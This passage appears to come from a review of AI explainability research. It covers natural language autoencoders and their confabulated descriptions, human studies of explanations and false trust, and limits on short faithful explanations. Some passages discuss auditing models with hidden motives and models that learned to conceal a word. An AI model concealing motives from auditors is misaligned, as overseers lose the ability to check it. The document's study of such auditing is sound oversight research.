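Their main objection, published in October 2026, is to judging descriptions by reconstruction. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second is about the activation's role, but it affects the score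 only through how its words change the reconstruction.

A false account can even score higher than a true one. Suppose the original activation is (1, 0). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from a true account of the activation's role, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If it happens to produce (0.96, 0.28) from a false account, the squared error is 0.08, so training favours the false account.

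Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The claim about the feature's role predicted how the answer would change, so the test could have refuted it.

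The deletion experiment does not settle the objection. True statements mattered more to reconstruction than false ones, but the experiment covered only statements about the input, not statements about the model's reasoning. False statements related to the subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness in meaning and not on truth.

The experiments with the rhyme and the reward are a better answer because they changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They propose that auditors routinely use the same procedure, starting by editing a statement about an activation's role and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor can apply the difference to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as it should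 if the statement is true. Otherwise, the statement remains unverified.

This would make NLA texts much more trustworthy for ordinary behaviour such as rhyming. It is harder to apply to a hidden motive, because the auditor may not know what behaviour the motive would produce.

### How little the score depends on details

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, had already measured part of this problem in July. Using one of Anthropic's released NLAs for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific statements with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of these changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive; in a control, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. However, paraphrasing also had little effect on reconstruction, while masking the content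 words made it much worse, which suggests that it depended mostly on the general subject.

In small artificial experiments, where the correct content of every activation was known, Dingeto also found private codes, in which the verbalizer consistently used a false word and the reconstructor learned to rely on it. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the false words but still relied on the true ones. Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, because a good paraphrase repeats the false statement, so swapping in an independent reconstructor is a useful additional check.

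### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

If NLA texts describe what activations do, they should help someone predict how a model will behave when its prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested this form of simulatability with the real user prompts from their study of self-explanations. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. One such edit renamed the function parameters that had misled Gemma 3 27B.

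Some predictors could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows the probability that each predictor ranked an edit that mattered above one that didn't, based on 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
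|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. For Opus, changing how often it could use the tools or how much of the conversation it could examine with them made no difference.

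The predictors used the tools and sometimes benefited. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model for a chatbot even though the model cannot generate text. The NLA's text never mentioned this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does wouldn't change the recommendation.

In another case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streaming channel, although the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's text described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect Gemma's choice. When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc".

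NLA texts usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the texts explicitly stated the causal link for only three. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, because a text can mention everything needed to identify an activation without stating what causes what.

NLAs may still be useful for auditing despite this result. The predictors already had the whole conversation, which often gave away the answer, whereas the motive in the auditing game was hidden. The test leaves open whether a single activation lacks information about cause and effect or contains information that current tools miss. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit and see what happens, so the test matters mainly as evidence about harder cases where that isn't possible.

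### Rewarding true statements

One remedy for confabulation is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy as well as reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B. After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the NLA's statements with the input and with several possible continuations. Statements about the input became substantially more accurate. The NLAs became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but did about as well as before on the other tests.

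Using the accuracy reward throughout training made the text vague, because a verbalizer can avoid errors by leaving out details. For a passage about an event for students of Korean, an NLA trained this way described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" that was likely at a university. The researchers therefore limited the reward to the end of training.

This remedy doesn't address the main objection. The judge neither rewarded nor penalized statements it couldn't check, such as those about the model's inner state. The reward can therefore make the text more accurate about the input without making it more accurate about what the activation does.

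### Modelling a range of possible activations

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction objective itself. They noticed that it can fail to reward text for being informative. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Text that correctly says the direction is horizontal rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of right and left is zero, just like the average of all four. If the reconstructor guesses "right" given this text, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The same guess without the text also has an average error of 2.

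Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy version of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy version points halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" in the text indicates that the original pointed right. To remove noise at many different levels, the reconstructor has to learn the whole range of activations that fit the text rather than a single best guess.

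| Model | Unsupported or contradicted statements, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted statements, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The texts remained about as useful for answering questions about the input and predicting its continuation. But well over half of their statements were still unsupported, and the new objective doesn't directly reward truth either. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that better reconstruction of this kind doesn't guarantee a faithful account of the mechanism.

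### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported that training an NLA for longer doesn't always make it more useful. They tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B at several points in training on tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In one, the NLA's text had to reveal when a passage of prose from between 1700 and 1920 was written. In another, Qwen answered a mathematics problem without writing any steps, and the text had to mention a plausible method.

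Scores on every task rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. Scores on the historical and mathematical tasks had fallen by round 500, although reconstruction was still improving. The ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer barely changed after round 100. Other abilities, such as revealing a word that a model had learned to conceal, kept improving for most of training.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, because the text has limited space, details that help reconstruction can crowd out details that would help an auditor. If so, choosing the NLA with the highest FVE could mean choosing a worse auditing tool. They recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks with known answers.

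The early gains show that NLAs can still be valuable. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B usually dated a passage more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the passage itself. Its activations therefore contained information that it didn't use when asked for the date directly.

### Changing the model being explained

Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model so that its activations are easier to read. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model's training to recover chosen facts from an activation, such as whether certain words appeared recently in the text. The model learns to store these facts in a form the predictors can read. In the artificial experiments, new NLAs for models trained this way stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

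The improvement was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. About 44% of the words the NLA listed as present were actually present, compared with 6% for a model trained without RECAP. A separate linear classifier was more reliable than the NLA at extracting information from the activations. It ranked a true statement above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP, so an auditor could use it to check the NLA's text.

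RECAP has to be part of the model's training, so it can't be used on a model that can't be retrained. It also covers only facts that someone has chosen in advance, so it would miss a motive that no one suspects. When Dingeto replaced the activations that stored the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. The classifier can therefore confirm that a fact is present in an activation, but the model may not be using it.

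## Whether people understand and can use the explanations

NIST's meaningful principle requires the intended readers to understand an explanation, and only experiments with people can show whether they do. Phillips and colleagues describe several ways to measure this. Researchers can ask people to rate an explanation, for example on how satisfying or difficult it is. They can also test whether people can predict the model's output for a new input, or measure how well people do a task with the model's help. Ratings are easy to collect, but people may feel they understand a model when they can't predict what it will do.

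### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other used eight features, including the distance to the subway.

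Some participants saw the model's coefficients (a "clear" model) and others saw only its prediction (a "black box"). The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw. Coefficients are a completely faithful explanation of a linear model, so if people misused the model, an inaccurate explanation couldn't be the reason.

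The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. Four groups each saw a different version of the model, and the fifth had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The group with the transparent two-feature model was best at guessing the model's predictions, and the group with the transparent eight-feature model was worst. Phillips and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people may find a less transparent model's predictions easier to guess, but this was true only when the models had eight features.

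Understanding the model didn't lead people to follow its predictions more closely. The researchers had expected participants' estimates to stay closer to the predictions of the clear two-feature model than to those of the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

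The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes the prediction far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people with a black box did. The later experiments investigated why:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the coefficients on very unusual apartments |
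|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected the model less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

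In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. People shown a black-box model apparently assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. This mistake may have helped them estimate the price, because it gave them a more sensible starting figure. But the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for a guess, so the mistaken guesses can't fully explain it.

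Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but it would also fit other reasons for overlooking the layout, because the warning pointed out the layout directly.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If someone first estimates $1 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and the person settles on $1.2 million, they have moved halfway, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5. The weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the black box with eight features. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

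All four experiments used one simple model and participants without special expertise. A property valuer, or a developer with time to study the coefficients, might use them better. The researchers themselves used the coefficients to work out which apartments would cause large errors.

### Pictures that explain an image classifier

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, with 50 people each, on explanations of image classifiers. The studies covered Grad-CAM heat maps and three networks designed to be readable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and its heat map shows the values it adds. ProtoPNet compares parts of photographs, as Rudin proposes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

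In one test, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds, in per cent:

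| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct answer picked from four when the network was right | Correct answer picked from four when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | Not tested |

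With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, so the explanations didn't stop people from believing them. The study can't show that explanations caused this false trust, because it had no comparison group without explanations, though it is often cited as a warning that they do.

An explanation can be hard to use even when it is part of the network's own calculation. BagNet predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so people could have identified its prediction by choosing the map with the most red. They succeeded only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. ProtoTree's explanations showed people which image parts the network had matched, but their ratings of how similar the parts were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's own scores.

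*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this was an unfair test of networks like ProtoPNet, because participants saw the comparisons sorted by class and without the network's scores, whereas the network uses both the scores and comparisons from all classes. But the HIVE researchers had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. A full ProtoTree explanation can involve ten decisions, and participants made only the last two. The results apply to these shortened explanations, but the full ones might have been even harder to use.

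### Whether explanations help people catch a language model's mistakes

More recent experiments compare answers with and without explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a language model's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, meaning an argument that the answer was right rather than an account of how the model reached it.

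Explanations raised people's agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Links to sources without an explanation worked better, raising agreement with correct answers to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68%, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

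People also relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves, which suggests that readers use the content of an explanation when an error is easy to see. For example, one explanation supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Most of the explanations for wrong answers contained no such contradiction.

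In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of text, with 25 people in each group. The participants had finished high school but probably couldn't solve the problems, which came from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers, half of which were wrong. The last column shows how often people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

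| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Text rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this, because people accepted wrong answers about as often with the reasoning text as without it. The evidence against one-sided arguments is slightly stronger, and arguments on both sides look promising. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

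In a larger experiment on fact-checking, explanations had no clear effect on whether people followed wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and how certain the system was, as a percentage. All three groups could click to open the underlying evidence.

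People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. The explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence, which 83% did without an explanation and 55% to 57% did with one. People did no worse for reading less in this experiment, where the evidence was close at hand, but a doctor or lawyer who reads an explanation instead of checking the evidence may do worse.

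### Feeling informed and being able to predict

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people do what they want to do. Ratings and tests can give very different impressions of the same explanation.

In the human study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They first saw only its answer to a related question, and later also saw its explanation of that answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This accuracy gain amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance.

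Some explanations distracted people. One participant changed a correct prediction of GPT-4's next answer after reading an irrelevant comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs. Language models acting as readers in the same study gained much more from explanations, about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, so tests with such readers may overstate how much people would benefit.

The ratings in the other experiments are no more reassuring. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after the fact. They gave the lowest rating to DeepSeek R1's own reasoning text, which may not be faithful either but at least came from the model that produced the answer. In the experiment with difficult factual questions, people rated the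 quality of the justification almost identically for correct and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7) when the answers came with an explanation but no sources. When sources were included too, the ratings differed somewhat more (5.99 and 5.44).

People may lower such ratings when they learn how they performed. Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still valued explanations, and on average wanted a model without them to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it, with the largest margin for high-risk uses.

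### How accurately people explain themselves

Phillips and colleagues cite psychological experiments as evidence that people explain their own decisions poorly. For example, people misreport which facial features they use to identify someone. Experts may find their decisions especially hard to explain, because practice makes the process automatic.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the classic experiment on "choice blindness", in which participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

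Those features can't have been the reason for the choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between the false reasons and true ones in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

But the experiment doesn't show that people know nothing about their reasons. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them. Other researchers ask people how much weight they gave to each feature of the options, then estimate the actual weights from their choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives a typical correlation of 0.40 to 0.70 between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, and a third to a half of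 participants correctly described their whole method of choosing. These were controlled choices between options with a few listed features, so people may know less about how they choose a face or a career.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Phillips and colleagues note that some people want machines to meet a much higher standard than humans, while others think it's enough for them to be as good. One argument for an equal standard is that it seems arbitrary for a hospital to accept a doctor's diagnosis without proof that the doctor's stated reasons are the real ones, but reject an equally accurate model for lack of such proof.

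That is a reasonable argument for using an accurate model without a faithful explanation, but not for trusting an unfaithful explanation. The hospital relies on the doctor's training and record as well as on the stated reasons, and it could judge the model by its record too. But if someone needs the explanation to find out whether the model based its diagnosis on the patient's lungs or on a printed label, a false explanation doesn't help them, even if a doctor might also have given one.

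The evidence about people is therefore more useful as a warning that fluent reasons can be wrong than as a standard for machines to meet. A model's reasons are also easier to test than a person's. Researchers can change one fact about a patient and run a model again with everything else the same, but they can't return a doctor to the moment before a diagnosis to do the same test.

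## A proof that short, completely faithful explanations fail in complex settings

Nobody can use an explanation that takes years to read, however accurate it is. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from this fact and prove that four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The AI system works in a complex environment, such as answering questions in ordinary language.
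- The system performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

In a talk about the paper, Suzuki and Wang gave simple examples of systems that avoid the conflict by dropping one condition. A chatbot that always replies "I am an AI" has a short and completely faithful explanation, but it performs badly. A program that repeats the user's words does its task perfectly and is easy to explain, but the task is trivial. A good language model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but an unreadable one. LIME's explanations are readable because they are not completely faithful.

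Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only certain heat-map scores, whereas this one covers explanations of any form.

### Complexity and performance in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a program of fewer than 100 characters can print it. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the record. The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x as input. If y is a copy of x, C(y | x) is tiny however long x is. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate the complexity of every text, although compressing a text gives an upper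 limit.

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, 1/Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the right output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. A model that is certain of the right output has a log perplexity of 0.

In this proof, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This definition concerns only the model's behaviour, so it amounts to perfect fidelity, whatever mechanism the explanation describes.

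Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead, reasoning that an explanation must be short to be interpretable. Someone reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year, at 7 bits per character. At that rate, reading a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years.

### The inequality and its proof

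For any input x, output y and completely faithful explanation e,

−log₂ Q(y | x) + 7|e| + small terms ≥ C(y | x),

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation. The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length in bits. Averaged over an environment, the expected log perplexity plus the expected length of the explanation must be at least the expected complexity of the output given the input, up to the small terms.

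The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the right output:

1. A computer uses the explanation to calculate the model's probability for each possible output.
2. It gives every output a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. An output with probability Q needs about −log₂ Q bits.
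3. A fixed decoder, the explanation and the codeword for y together form a program that prints y.
4. The shortest program that prints y can't be longer than this one, so C(y | x) is at most the combined length of the three parts.

The decoder accounts for part of the constant. The logarithm is the cost of marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

As an invented example, suppose the right answer to a question is a 1,000-bit access key with no pattern, and the question gives no clue to it. The key's complexity is then about 1,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, the inequality gives these minimum lengths:

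| Probability the model gives to the key | Log perplexity | Minimum length of a completely faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 999 bits, or 143 characters |
| 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 400 bits | 600 bits, or 86 characters |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The model in the last row assigns equal probability to every 1,000-bit key, so "it guesses at random" explains it completely. The model in the first row has memorised the key, so any text that lets a computer reproduce its behaviour must contain nearly all the information in the key.

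### What the bound rules out at realistic lengths

A program can always print a text by containing a copy of it, so a text's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a 300-word answer, it could require an explanation of at most about 300 words, which would take 75 seconds to read. The actual minimum would be lower, because English text can be compressed and the model's log perplexity is above zero. The theorem could require an explanation that takes a year to read only if the output also took about a year to read.

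If a model always answers a prompt with "Tokyo", then "it answers 'Tokyo'" is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, although it gives no reason for the answer. A model that chooses its words partly at random is harder to explain, because the explanation has to reproduce the probability of every possible answer. This might take a text nearly as long as the model's weights, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

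The limit is higher for images, because an uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 25 million bits, as many as a text that takes 55 hours to read. But thousands of different pictures may suit the same prompt, so even a good model assigns each one a tiny probability. The log perplexity may then account for most of the complexity and leave little for the explanation.

Suzuki and Wang also note that every model's expected log perplexity is at least the environment's entropy, which measures how random the right outputs are. If the expected complexity were no higher than the entropy, the log perplexity alone would satisfy the inequality, and the explanation could be arbitrarily short. They prove that the complexity can exceed the entropy with the example of an environment where one long, patternless text is always the right output, much like the access key. The bound therefore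 matters to the extent that outputs contain fixed information that the input doesn't supply, such as memorised facts.

They don't calculate the bound for any real system, and they consider the complexity of a realistic environment practically impossible to compute. Instead, they argue that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write well. This is evidence that writing as a whole is complex, but the inequality depends on the complexity of single outputs. For example, a table of a million random yes-or-no answers has no short description, but each answer is only one bit, so the theorem allows an extremely short explanation for each.

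The same mathematics gives a stronger result for explanations of a whole model. If all million questions count as one input and all the answers as one output, the output's complexity is about a million bits. A completely faithful explanation of a model that answers every question correctly with near certainty then can't be much shorter than 143,000 characters, or about two hours' reading. If a model had memorised 10 billion bits of such arbitrary facts, such an explanation would take two and a half years to read without a break. A short, completely faithful explanation of an entire large language model is therefore very unlikely to exist, although there may be a short explanation of one of its answers.

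Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, reaches the conclusion about whole models more directly. Any explanation simpler than the model's own shortest program must give a different output for some input, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the model. But the difference might affect only one input in a trillion. Rao's theorem also doesn't rule out that a simpler model could perform equally well, as Rudin hopes. Suzuki and Wang's inequality does rule this out when the outputs are complex enough, since it applies to every model that performs well.

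### Long explanations and nearly faithful ones

Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation is readable only if it has a regular pattern, in which case a short version exists. But requiring an explanation to be short is too strict for some purposes, because people often use long, irregular texts, such as encyclopedias and legal codes, by looking up the part they need. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves may be too long to take in, but it can classify each case with ten questions, and a reader who wants to understand one decision needs only those ten. Checking whether the tree ever uses race would require going through every branch, but a computer could do that.

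The bound also depends on what the reader already knows. The constant in the inequality includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If this program is a language model that can name every capital city, "it gives the correct capital" may be enough to reproduce hundreds of answers. But such a program is billions of bits long, so the constant becomes too large for the inequality to limit how short the explanation can be. People also bring a great deal of knowledge to what they read.

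Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but their inequality already limits how much shorter a close approximation can be. An explanation that gives a probability for every output can be treated as a model, and it is a completely faithful explanation of that model. If it always gives the right output at least half the probability that the original model does, its log perplexity is at most 1 bit higher, so the minimum length falls by at most 1 bit. A much shorter explanation must predict the outputs much less well or, like a heat map, not predict them at all. Clustering has a similar trade-off between readability and compact clusters, called the price of explainability.

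Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. That assumption is sensible for a whole language model, but their theorem gives little reason to expect that a complete explanation of a single credit decision, where the output is one word or number, would be too long.

### Why short explanations are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. One common kind of explanation is the smallest set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone who has a guarantor or who has both a job and savings. For an applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor, the smallest set is the job and the savings.

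With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion sets of features to consider, and checking a set of ten could mean trying all million or so combinations of the other 20. No shortcut works for every neural network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is because a network can represent any logical formula. Checking whether the output stays the same with no features fixed then means checking whether the formula's value ever changes, which is a well-known hard problem.

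*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their individual decisions. Under standard assumptions, these questions are easier to answer for linear models and decision trees than for neural networks, so the paper ranks both as more interpretable.

The search for circuits has the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections can form 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of the search are intractable, and that some can't even be approximated efficiently. These are worst-case results, so the search may be easier in trained networks. Programs such as ACDC find small circuits in practice, but they can't guarantee that no smaller one exists. The smallest circuit also isn't always the best explanation,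 as with the "A or B" model.

### Using proofs to test an explanation

An incomplete explanation can still support a guarantee about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small networks to prove a minimum accuracy for each. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

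The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 9, 31, 30, the number 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets almost all the rest.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many lists don't need separate checks. For example, suppose a network is right on lists made only of 5, 30 and 31, such as 5, 5, 31, 30, and on lists made only of 9, 30 and 31, such as 9, 9, 31, 30. Then it must also be right on 5, 9, 31, 30, because the attention head's output is a weighted average. The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

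Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. These are average results for three of them:

| Knowledge used in the proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| How the network's parts combine | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| The attention and copying mechanism | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

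Understanding the networks better made much shorter proofs possible, but the guarantees became weaker because the explanation wasn't entirely faithful. The networks still pick the right number over 99.9% of the time, so the drop in proven accuracy to 70.2% comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions. This is partly because a simple proof assumes the worst case for each part separately, even if those cases can't occur together. Knowing which parts hardly vary let the researchers avoid some of these impossible combinations. Without that step, the proven accuracy was only 34.9%.

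The short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fit this approximation more closely. The strength of a guarantee can therefore test how faithful an explanation is. This test is stricter than an average over sample inputs because it accounts for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have.

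The method can also help choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn group operations, which generalise modular addition and include combining two reorderings of the same objects. The paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs and stronger guarantees than earlier ones.

### Why the proofs don't yet scale

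Small errors can grow very large in a worst-case proof. Suppose each layer of a network can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own. The largest possible error is then about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after 30. The actual errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation. They suggest that researchers could look for guarantees about typical cases instead.

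Another obstacle was that researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct several layers. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for individual MLP layers, but the errors are too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model. Some of the error arises because several features affect the same unit. A training penalty reduced this overlap in a small model that writes children's stories. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

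Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result for larger models. They take a sentence, consider every version made by replacing words with synonyms, and calculate how far a sparse autoencoder's copy of an activation could be from the original. For an early layer of GPT-2, they could usually prove that no number in the copy was off by more than 1, which is about as much as the synonyms can change the activation. The errors were larger in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase wasn't just a weakness of the proofs.

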